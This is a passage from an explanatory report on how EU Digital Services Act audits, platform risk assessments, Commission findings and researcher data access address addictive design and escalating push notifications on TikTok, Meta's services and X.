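Companies rarely let outsiders see their logs voluntarily. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires some of them to give outsiders access, but its strictest duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Neither those duties nor the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces covers Ana's language app or private chats with a companion.

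Each of these large services must pay for an independent audit every year. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces the provision on audit reports, under which the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable.

An auditor doesn't have to pose as a user. X (2025) published an audit meant to evaluate, "with reasonable assurance", the systems and processes it had set up to comply. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first round of audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed a standard rooted in financial auditing, under which they inspect documents, question staff, and watch and repeat procedures. These methods can confirm that a cap on notifications exists on the day of the visit,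 but they are poorly suited to finding out what a learned model does on a user's fortieth day of inactivity.

Relying on a platform's own description of its system is also risky. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. Solarova and colleagues recommend adding simulated users to the official audits.

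The published audits contain little about escalation. The accounting firm KPMG, which does this kind of audit itself, compares 23 of them in *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). On Article 25, the ban on manipulative interfaces, half the opinions were positive, 30% were positive with comments and 15% reached no conclusion. The single negative opinion concerned infinite scroll and time-limited offers. KPMG lists no finding about push notifications.

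On the duty to reduce systemic risks, which covers addictive design, 30% of audit opinions were positive, 43% were positive with comments, 9% were negative and 17% were inconclusive. Auditors often declined to reach a conclusion about social media platforms because the European Commission was already investigating them, so the audits are least informative about some of the platforms that regulators most suspect. The auditors gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram.

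The auditor's independence is also a weakness, because the platform chooses and pays its auditor. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its peers, and X then hired another firm, BDO. KPMG found no negative opinions on X's individual obligations in the reports published in late 2025, although the overall opinion was negative because of the Commission's investigations. X may have improved, but an outsider can't rule out that the new auditor was more lenient.

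Platforms also have to assess their own risks. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (Isola, 2026) compares the assessments from 2023 to 2025. Meta didn't treat addictive design as a separate risk for Facebook or Instagram, explaining that effects on health were relevant to all its risk areas. TikTok listed ten risks in 2023, none of them about excessive use. It added online well-being in 2024, a few months after the Commission opened proceedings, and described measures such as a default 60-minute daily limit for minors.

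The European Commission has gone further than the auditors. For its preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026, it analysed internal data and documents as well as the company's answers to its questions. It concluded that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night, and that users could easily dismiss its time-management tools. In July, the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) also named push notifications. According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, build in real breaks and make its recommendations less focused on engagement. None of these demands depends on what Meta's systems do when a user withdraws.

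### What researchers can ask for

Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers study large platforms through two routes. The first, which covers data that is already public, has worked badly. In 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had burdened researchers with procedures that often yielded partial or unreliable data, as SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what sock puppets had seen with what the platforms' research tools returned months later, and some posts were no longer available by then. A reminder sent to one person's phone is never public, so this route is of little use for studying escalation.

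The second route is more promising. Under rules in force since October 29, 2025, researchers vetted by the authorities can request internal data to study systemic risks, and platforms may have to provide it in a secure environment. KPMG found that platforms had prepared for such requests but received none during the latest audit period, which ended before the rules took effect.

A short request for data on escalation could ask for the number of notifications and emails sent on each day of a user's inactivity, broken down by experimental group, with separate figures for the most heavily contacted 1% of users. It could also ask for the wording of the messages and the share of recipients who later switched notifications off. With those records, researchers could see how the pressure changed as real people withdrew, including on day 90, which a 60-day audit with test accounts would not reach.
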